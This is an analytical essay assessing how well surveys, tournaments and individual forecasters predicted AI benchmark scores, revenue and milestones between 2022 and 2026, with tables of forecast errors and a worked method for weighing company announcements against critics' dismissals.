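A new survey of AI researchers appeared during a public alarm in the autumn of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Coxon's resignation had set off a wave of warnings two months earlier, and in early October Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the results of a national poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

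The closest earlier figure comes from ESPAI, which asked in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose slower progress (5% much slower and 30% somewhat slower), and 39% chose faster progress. Measured support for slowing down was at least 15 percentage points higher three years later, but the two questions aren't equivalent. ESPAI didn't offer stopping as an answer, and it asked about all AI projects in the world, while "frontier AI development" suggests a few large companies.

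Part of the rise could also come from who replied. If 40% of researchers favoured a slowdown and they were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others, the odds of 40 to 60 would become 60 to 60, and the survey would show an even split. "More than half" is therefore compatible with a true figure of about 40%, unless the survey team kept selection smaller than that. ESPAI tries to limit selection by keeping its invitation vague, but this works less well after a month of headlines about extinction. Almost any AI researcher who received a questionnaire about the future of the field in October 2026 could have guessed some of the questions. How much weight the figure deserves depends on whom the team invited, how many replied, and whether the answers came in before or after the September warnings.

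Some of the change in opinion is probably real, and it began long before that autumn. In 2016, 49% of ESPAI's respondents thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median respondent already gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance in 2016, though Sandle describes unease about the pace of AI as having spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

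Support for a slowdown is a preference and doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% may want to slow down because the loss would be so great, while another who puts it at 10% may want to continue because of the diseases AI could cure. If the share who favor a slowdown rises, researchers may see more danger, or they may have become less willing to accept the same danger. AI Impacts could distinguish these explanations by repeating its 2023 questions on extinction and the rate of progress and inviting researchers in the same way.

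## How forecasts of AI progress compared with outcomes, 2022 to 2026

Most of the dates researchers gave in ESPAI are decades away, so nobody can check them yet. Other forecasters answered questions about the next few years, and many of the results are now available. These results come from a 2022 tournament, a reader survey at the start of 2025, the monthly LEAP panel, and an October 2026 article in which Benjamin Todd graded several groups of forecasters, including company leaders and himself.

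### The tournament of 2022

The XPT surveyed 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved.

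| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One miss at these odds would prove little, because events with a 9% chance do happen, but four are harder to attribute to chance. If the tests were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that AI would reach all four results, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. Counted as one surprise, the outcome was two and a half times as likely under the experts' forecasts as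 under the superforecasters', which is only modest evidence that the experts forecast better.

The superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would reach the Olympiad gold-medal standard in 2035. It did so in July 2025, so the actual wait was about a fifth as long as the forecast wait.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally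 accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The rules' overall success therefore doesn't show that they would have predicted the AI scores. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

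### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, asked readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The respondents differed from both the general public and typical AI researchers. Three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

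| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
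| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some rows give two starting scores, one from before OpenAI announced o3 and one from after. The median forecasts were very close to the actual scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some people who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought companies wouldn't report high hacking scores, to avoid scrutiny.

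The FrontierMath median was right partly by luck, because forecasts made before the o3 announcement were too low on the whole, those made after it were slightly too high, and the errors cancelled. The later forecasters had a real reason to raise their estimates, but the figure of about 25% they saw was OpenAI's own, and o3's highest score in Epoch's tests was 18.7%. This is a small but clear case of a company's favourable figure raising a forecast.

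The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The actual figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would give $21.8 billion from the corrected starting figure. That correction accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The rest comes from growth that almost nobody in this unusually optimistic group expected.

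Respondents also gave OpenAI a 30% chance of raising its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during the year, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much AI would help beginners. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the rating is a company's judgement, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for beginners on the core tasks, and an event given a 30% chance is not very surprising when it happens.

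About a third of respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, which is about right for 80% confidence. On revenue, only 58% did.

The AI Digest's readers did much better on benchmarks than the XPT participants, but the comparison is unfair to the XPT participants, who were forecasting about three years ahead before ChatGPT existed. The AI Digest's readers were forecasting one year ahead and already knew about o3.

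### The monthly panel

LEAP surveys people with more formal expertise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
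|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |

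Experts made the FrontierMath forecast in 2025, looking more than five years ahead, but AI passed 75% within about a year. The waiting-time ratio is therefore 0.2 or less. Some of the gap comes from faulty problems in the test, because scores rose when Epoch corrected them. Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more by 2030, so the panel had not ruled out such high scores.

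The programming result needs more caution. In November and December 2025, the experts gave a median forecast of 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two of which no model had solved before, so the advance was smaller than a rise from one problem to five suggests. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps on a different set of problems. Both figures are far above 14%.

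The panel's time-horizon forecast almost exactly matched the old trend of one doubling every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. The survey was still open on 8 May, when METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Selected organisations had been using that model since April, so the starting value was already below the best existing system's time horizon.

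Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the two companies' combined revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first part of 2026. It passed the superforecasters' forecast for December several months early.

### Todd's marking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts of AI progress from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long, which is a better record than that of the car companies that promised robotaxis.

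At the beginning of 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem, and press reports suggested it was the one about fluid flow. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved that problem in September 2026, about 20 months later, or 1.1 times as long as Hassabis had suggested.

Todd also graded "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. He thinks events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Two of the scenario's writers gave slightly lower estimates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65% in February 2026, and a preliminary update in July raised that to about 75%. Their estimates give waiting-time ratios, the inverse of the pace, of about 1.5 and 1.3. At 65% of the pace,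 a change the scenario placed in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication, would take 32 to 51 months and arrive between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it later still, because they think growth in computing power and staff will slow.

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. "AI 2027" predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Critics often cite "AI 2027" as an example of hype, but its dates were much closer to the outcomes than the XPT superforecasters' date for the Olympiad. The scenario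 described what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later.

Todd's assessment of his own predictions needs the most care. His looser predictions of March 2025 were not formal forecasts, and he alone decided which ones were on track. The forecasts he made as a LEAP panellist are stronger evidence, since he had to commit to numbers in advance. Three outcomes fell inside his ranges, but scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were far above them. He had expected 32% and 23% respectively by the end of 2026. His forecast that the leading companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Critics had accused Todd's original article of uncritically accepting company hype, so he benefits from finding that he was too cautious. That is a reason to check his summary against the underlying figures, and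 those in the LEAP table support it for mathematics and programming.

Not every record fits his title's claim that almost everyone underestimates AI. By its own marking, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, got 33 of its 69 forecasts since 2018 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. It attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. One miss was a 2023 forecast that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The report did best on products and company behaviour and worst on investment and geopolitics. These were bold forecasts of specific events within a year, which are easier to get wrong by being early than forecasts of test scores.

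Forecasters also did well on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. But eighteen months is a short time, and "no large effect this year" is nearly always a safe forecast for a whole economy. Forecasters underestimated use of AI as well as its capability. They expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also badly underestimated AI revenue, which is another measure of use, though companies' spending on AI hasn't yet changed the national figures much.

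### Why superforecasters missed by the most

One explanation is that superforecasters took bold claims about AI for hype and discounted them. This can be checked because teams in the XPT had to write out their reasons, many of which *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes. These reasons are indirect evidence, since they concern the arrival of advanced AI and the risk of catastrophe, not the four tests in the table, and a team's summary doesn't show which member held which view.

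Some teams explicitly discounted hype. One wrote that the forecasts of AI experts and enthusiasts "should be taken with a grain of salt". Two teams cited earlier bold claims, such as Ray Kurzweil's, that hadn't come true. Another argued for giving little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on AI danger, because of his confidence and his record. But teams also noticed underestimation, and one observed that progress in particular areas of AI was "often ahead of expert predictions". The evidence of overpromising came from the distant past and the evidence of underestimation from the recent past, and many teams gave more weight to the older evidence.

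This makes the hype explanation hard to separate from the criticism that superforecasters relied on slow base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases, and superforecasters do well on political questions largely by starting from one. One team said its members were split between projecting from the last year or two and taking the long view, in which people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years. The members who took the long view were using past hype as their base rate.

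The teams' forecasts of technical trends are a sharper test because they don't depend on anyone's promises. The XPT participants knew that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. Hadshar calculates in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the superforecasters' range for the years to 2030 was about 1.2 to 1.6 a year, all below the past rate. One team explained that such rates are hard to sustain and "usually revert to the mean". Some doubted that anyone would keep updating the record, which would be a reason to forecast a low figure regardless of AI progress.

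The superforecasters were just as cautious about spending on the largest training runs, which they expected to grow by 6–11% a year. Epoch's researchers, working later and with newer data, used 34–91%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the superforecasters were looking as far as 2050, when slower growth is more likely. One team recorded a suggestion that the recent spending spree had been "just researchers showing off", which discounts the spending as hype. But other teams thought that costs had been flat for a few years or that computing would get cheaper. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending and efficiency into Epoch's model and left the rest unchanged, the median date for AI that transforms the economy moved from 2036 to 2065. A forecaster can therefore reach a much later date by assuming that growth will slow, without dismissing any claim.

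Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue. They had little hype to discount, because past revenue shows what companies earned rather than what they promised. The AI Digest's respondents were far from sceptical of hype, and they still underestimated revenue by half.

Limited technical knowledge explains some of the XPT result. The experts gave the four outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, and Hadshar notes limited evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to technical fields. But the experts' average was only 25%. If knowledge of computing were the main explanation, the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists should have differed clearly from those of its economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, few of them statistically significant. The LEAP panel's overall forecasts for FrontierMath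 and programming were too low.

Todd blamed some of his misses on treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, and FrontierMath shows how much that mistake can matter. The best score was about 2% before o3 in late 2024 and 40.7% a year later. A straight line through those two points reaches 70% by September 2026. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which can be extended by projecting growth in the odds of a right answer. Those odds rose 34-fold in that year, from about 1:49 to about 2:3. At the same rate, they would reach between 9:1 and 10:1 after nine more months, which is a score of 91%. The actual score was 94%, on the corrected problems.

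Anyone who drew a straight line came out about 20 points too low because of the choice of scale alone. The scale can't be the main cause, though, because forecasters also underestimated revenue, which isn't a percentage and has no ceiling. The XPT teams knew about S-shaped curves. One wrote that nobody can tell where the bend will come while growth is still exponential, and used the curve to argue for expecting a slowdown.

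Forecasters also often started from outdated figures. LEAP's respondents used a baseline of 2% for the share of American work hours assisted by AI, but a later version of the same research put the share at about 4%. The revenue and time-horizon questions also had outdated baselines. When a quantity doubles every few months, a forecast that treats a four-month-old figure as current will be too low even if its growth rate is right.

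The rules for settling a question can also lower forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he answered LEAP's question about a Millennium Prize problem, which counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. The Institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so Mayland gave 2% for 2027. A low forecast on this question is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems. His forecast will very probably prove accurate, although AI solved the fluid-flow problem in 2026. The Institute took seven years to recognise the only solution it has accepted so far, so the answer could be "no" even for 2030.

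Mayland also shows that a superforecaster can weigh a company's claim without dismissing it. He considered whether Hassabis's statement was hyperbole, decided to give it weight, and put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median. He suspects that some of the others never saw the statement. For self-driving cars, he relied on a base rate instead. He took their 0.27% share of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024 and doubled it every year to get 2.2% for 2027, while the median expert forecast was 7.3%. He expected cities and regulators to hold the cars back. Waymo's slow growth in 2026 suggests that he was right to use a cautious base rate for that question.

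The evidence best fits the explanation that superforecasters' forecasts were too low because they generally expected fast growth to slow down. The written reasons show that distrust of hype contributed to this expectation, but the forecasts would probably have been too low even without that distrust. Nobody has published a comparison of XPT participants' reasons on the four test questions with their accuracy, which would settle how much of the error came from distrust of hype.

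The same expectation was still visible in spring 2026. The median expert on LEAP expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach eight hours in 2030. If it doubled every seven months from its April 2026 level of 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. But by then the superforecasters expected the milestone sooner than the experts did, with a median of 2028. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. They hadn't gained engineering expertise in those nine months, but they had seen more data, and they are good at changing their minds when they do. This also counts against the idea that a lack of technical knowledge was the main problem.

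### Accuracy and estimates of risk

In the XPT, superforecasters gave much lower chances than AI experts both to the test scores AI went on to achieve and to human extinction from AI. Their underestimates of the scores don't establish that they also underestimated the danger. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter didn't lean towards high or low estimates. The resolved questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a measure based only on the AI questions might give a different result.

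The AI Digest survey gives a narrower check with a similar result. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of when machines will replace people.

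The next large batch of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five experts answered.

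## Estimating the direction of error and correcting for it

To correct for hype and counter-hype, a forecaster first needs to know whether past forecasts tended to be too early or too late. The table pools 25 dated forecasts, made between 1957 and 2025, and gives the geometric mean of the waiting-time ratios in each group (above 1 is too early, below 1 too late). Some events still haven't happened, so their ratios are minimums, and a few of the low ratios are maximums. The averages treat both as exact.

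| Type | Forecasters | Cases | Range | Geometric mean | Direction | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI pioneers and Japan's national project, 1957–81 | 4 | 2.3 to 4 | At least 3.3 | Too early | Weak; all four are famous failures |
| Capability | Brin, Hinton and Hassabis, since 2012 | 3 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 0.9 | None clear | Weak; two rely on narrow definitions of success |
| Capability | Writers of "AI 2027" | 1 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1.4 | Too early | Weak; could still change |
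| Capability | AI researchers in ESPAI | 5 | 0.06 to 0.8 | 0.17 | Too late | Firm for mathematics only |
| Capability | Expert panels and superforecasters | 3 | 0.2 or less | At most 0.2 | Too late | Fairly firm for test scores |
| Deployment | Companies, on self-driving cars | 7 | 1.6 to 4.5 | At least 2.5 | Too early | Firm for these cars |
| Deployment | Hinton, on radiologists | 1 | At least 2.0 | At least 2.0 | Too early | One case |
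| Deployment | AI Digest readers, on AI revenue | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Too late | One case, though superforecasters later made the same error |

The ESPAI row includes a forecast from 2016, when the median researcher expected AI to need 50 years to prove theorems fit for the top journals, but AI did it within ten. The revenue ratio uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and assumes that revenue grew at a constant percentage rate. Revenue rose from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, so it would have taken about seven months to pass the $16 billion that readers expected for the full year.

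The 25 ratios average 0.9, which is close to accurate only because opposite errors cancel out. The capability forecasts average 0.6 and the deployment forecasts at least 2.1. The capability average also combines opposite errors, with the pioneers at 3.3 and the surveyed researchers at 0.17. Company leaders did well on the two forecasts here, but Todd's broader rule of thumb for them, a ratio of 1 to 3, suggests that they lean slightly early.

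A forecasting tournament showed a similar pattern with better data. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Over all 69 questions, outcomes fell about equally often in every part of the range forecasters had given, as they should if forecasts are unbiased. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, though this could be chance.

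The analyst doubted some of these measures. The computing questions covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and most of the forecasts came due before or very soon after ChatGPT's release. Counts of papers and supercomputers also don't measure deployment in the usual sense. The tournament is therefore good evidence that forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks, but weaker evidence that they were too hopeful about everything else.

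### Famous failures

People remember missed deadlines better than events that arrived earlier than predicted, and this alone can reverse the estimated direction of error. Suppose that, of 100 forecast events, 60 arrive in half the predicted time and 40 take twice as long. The geometric mean of the ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.87, so the forecasts were too late on average. If writers remember all 40 late arrivals but only six of the 60 early ones, the mean for the remembered cases is 1.7, and the forecasts seem too early.

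Collections of well-known predictions have this fault by design. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five, including Ray Kurzweil's. Such a sample is reasonable for examining how people argue about AI, but not for measuring how often they are wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest public predictions, and one of the five settled by September 2026 had come true. The State of AI Report, which grades every forecast it publishes, was fully right 48% of the time. Five cases are too few to show that the loudest predictions do worse, since a source that is right 48% of the time would get at most one of five right about a fifth of the time.

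Critics are almost absent from the table because the ratio can only be calculated for forecasts with a date. Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy" gives no predicted wait, so it can't be included, whereas the error in a company's promise of robotaxis by 2019 can be measured to the month. In January 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". The ratio is already at least 2.9 if he meant within a year, but the forecast isn't due yet if he meant within a decade. Including undated dismissals of things that have since happened would pull the averages down.

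Selection can also make forecasters look too cautious. Four of the five ESPAI forecasts in the table are about mathematics, and people checked them because AI's successes there made news. Levermore (2023) avoided this by checking all 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The researchers' answers implied that about nine would be possible by February 2023, and Levermore judged that ten were, though there were misses in both directions. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts had been 90% sure AI would beat people at Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

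Levermore then tested whether lengthening or shortening the researchers' predicted waits would have improved their forecasts. Their average squared error was 0.21, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5, to correct for hype, raised the error to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5, to correct for excessive caution, raised it to 0.29. Some judgements about which tasks were possible were subjective, and AI's largest successes in mathematics came later. But correcting this group's forecasts in either direction before 2023 would probably have made them worse.

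### Forecasts without an outcome

Nine of the table's 25 ratios are minimums because those forecasts are still unresolved. An analyst who left them out would keep only two of the nine deployment forecasts, Brin's on public rides (1.6) and the one on revenue (0.6), which average 1.0. The strongest pattern in the table would disappear because the worst forecasts are among those left out.

Long forecasts create the opposite error. If a panel says in 2023 that an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, the forecast can be scored in 2026 only if the event has already happened, so every scored ratio will be 0.15 or less, even if the panel is perfectly calibrated. If the chance of the event is the same every year, a 50% chance over 20 years means about a 10% chance in the first three. With six such events, there is about an 11% chance that at least two happen within three years, and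 a higher chance if the events are related.

In the 2023 ESPAI round, two of the six milestones that researchers placed furthest in the future had arrived by 2026, both in mathematics. This is only suggestive evidence that researchers were too cautious in general. The evidence that they were too cautious about mathematics is stronger, because they gave distant dates in three rounds of the survey and superforecasters made the same mistake about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

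The apparent direction of a forecast's error can also reverse before the forecast period ends. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded progress at 65% of the pace predicted in "AI 2027", which made the scenario's dates look too early. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor the scenario had placed five months later. On that one measure, progress expected to take about 23 months took 18, a ratio of actual to predicted time of 0.8. Both results can be right, because the 65% averages many kinds of prediction and the newer figure covers only one. The newer figure also depends on a single estimate that METR considers very uncertain.

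### Forecasts that share a source

The same post, which has six authors, shows how quickly separate forecasts can converge. In August, the author who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's entire research staff before 2029. After METR's assessment, all six expected this to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. The forecasts all moved on the same piece of evidence, so every one of them will be wrong if METR's estimate is too high. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores had jumped in the same way after OpenAI announced o3's result, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

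Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured this dependence in a sample of the public record up to August 2026. Of 71 quantitative results, such as benchmark scores and field experiments, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. To find how many independent sources this amounts to, Costa squared each source's share of the results, added the squares and divided 1 by the total. METR's 73% share contributes 0.54 to that total, and the other shares add almost nothing. A forecaster who has read all 71 results therefore has evidence from the equivalent of about 1.85 equally represented sources. Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis, so the figure doesn't describe the whole field. He doesn't blame METR, whose careful records made the calculation possible.

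Errors spread in the same way. Ten years after Grace showed that the best-known finding about expert AI predictions rested on a misread spreadsheet, Sarma and colleagues still cited that finding as evidence that experts do no better than anyone else.

The forecasts in the table aren't independent, and accounting for this reverses the direction of the average error. Six of the low ratios come from cautious forecasts about mathematics, and one surprise, the rapid improvement of reasoning models, explains most of them. The seven self-driving promises also influenced each other, as companies answered their rivals' announcements. If the six mathematics forecasts count as one case and the seven promises as another, the average of the whole table moves from 0.9 to 1.2, and the forecasts seem slightly too early instead of slightly too late. The average for all forecasts therefore isn't worth using.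 The direction of error within each group is more reliable, because every self-driving promise ran late and every mathematics forecast by a surveyed group was too late.

### Turning claims into odds

Muehlhauser raised the question of how to adjust today's forecasts for past errors in connection with the AI winters. The crudest way is to multiply every date by the forecaster's past ratio, but Levermore's test shows how that can backfire, and it doesn't work for claims without dates. A better method is to multiply the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the source is to make it if it is true than if it is false.

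Suppose a forecaster gives some AI capability a 20% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4. A company that announces 90% of real capabilities and 30% of false ones then announces this one. The announcement is three times as likely if the capability is real, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. Next, a critic who dismisses 50% of real capabilities and 90% of false ones dismisses it. The dismissal is 5/9 as likely if the capability is real, so the odds fall to 15 to 36, or 29%.

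Counting cases makes it easier to see why. Suppose there are 1,000 possible capabilities, each with a 20% chance of being real, so that 200 are real and 800 aren't. The company announces 180 of the real ones and 240 of the others. The critic then dismisses 90 of the 180 real ones and 216 of the 240 others.

| Company | Critic | Real | Not real | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces | Dismisses | 90 | 216 | 29% |
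| Announces | Doesn't dismiss | 90 | 24 | 79% |
| Doesn't announce | Dismisses | 10 | 504 | 2% |
| Doesn't announce | Doesn't dismiss | 10 | 56 | 15% |

If a critic who rejects nearly every false announcement does not reject a given one, the chance that it is true rises to 79%. The company's silence is also evidence, though weaker if the company has reasons for secrecy.

A cynical forecaster might ignore every claim because both sides exaggerate, and stay at 20%. This does little harm in the 306 disputed cases, where the cynic's average squared error is 0.216, against 0.208 for the forecaster who says 29%. But over all 1,000 cases the cynic's error is 0.16 and the other forecaster's is 0.10, because the cynic also ignores the two sources when they agree. Staying at 20% is right only when the multipliers cancel, for example if one is 3 and the other 1/3.

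Someone else might take the company to mean 100% and the critic to mean 0%, and settle on 50%. In the disputed cases this is the worst of the three rules, with an error of 0.25. It gives each side's confidence the same weight, which feels fair, but ignores their records and how likely the capability was before anyone spoke. It also rewards exaggeration, since a source can pull the average towards itself by taking a more extreme position.

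The calculation assumes that the company and the critic err independently, meaning that once we know whether a capability is real, knowing what the company announced doesn't help predict the critic's response. This assumption often fails. Suppose the company's false announcements come with convincing films that fool the critic half the time. The critic now dismisses half of the real announcements and half of the false ones, so a dismissal carries no information and the right estimate stays at 43%. A dismissal is also uninformative if the critic dismisses everything that company announces. Agreement can mislead too, if a second company is only repeating the first one's claim and a forecaster counts it twice.

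### How well the remedies work

The 90% and 30% in the example are invented, and nobody can observe the real rates directly, because that would require a list of everything a company might have announced and didn't. But a forecaster can estimate the company's multiplier from how often its past claims came true and a fair estimate of how likely each one looked beforehand. If 43% of its claims came true when informed outsiders would have given them a 20% chance, the odds went from 1:4 to 3:4, so the multiplier is about 3.

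Most records are too short to give a precise multiplier. The AI Forecast Ledger's sample has one success in five forecasts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 72%. Accuracy also varies by subject. If partly correct forecasts count as half, the State of AI Report scored 75% on products and company behaviour but 38% on investment, where it had made only four forecasts. No group reliably beats the others. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted AI test results more accurately than superforecasters did. In a contest on 2023 benchmark scores described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated progress by more than the other forecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a good short-run record is little help in choosing whom to believe about extinction.

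**Outside testing.** Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that third parties often get substantially lower scores than developers report. That supports discounting companies' own figures, although an outsider who puts less effort into prompts and tools will also get a lower score. Confirmation from a good independent tester can be strong evidence. If the tester confirms 80% of true capability claims and 5% of false ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, which raises the 20% in the example to 80%.

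The weakness at present is that there are few testers. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, only seven had both a METR time horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used in training, so people outside the companies could check a forecast linking the two against only those seven. Changing the test can shift even a careful tester's results. For seven systems that METR measured on both versions of its time-horizon test, Costa found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A trend of one doubling every seven months would then look like one every six, without any change in the models. The margin of error runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true effect could be slight.

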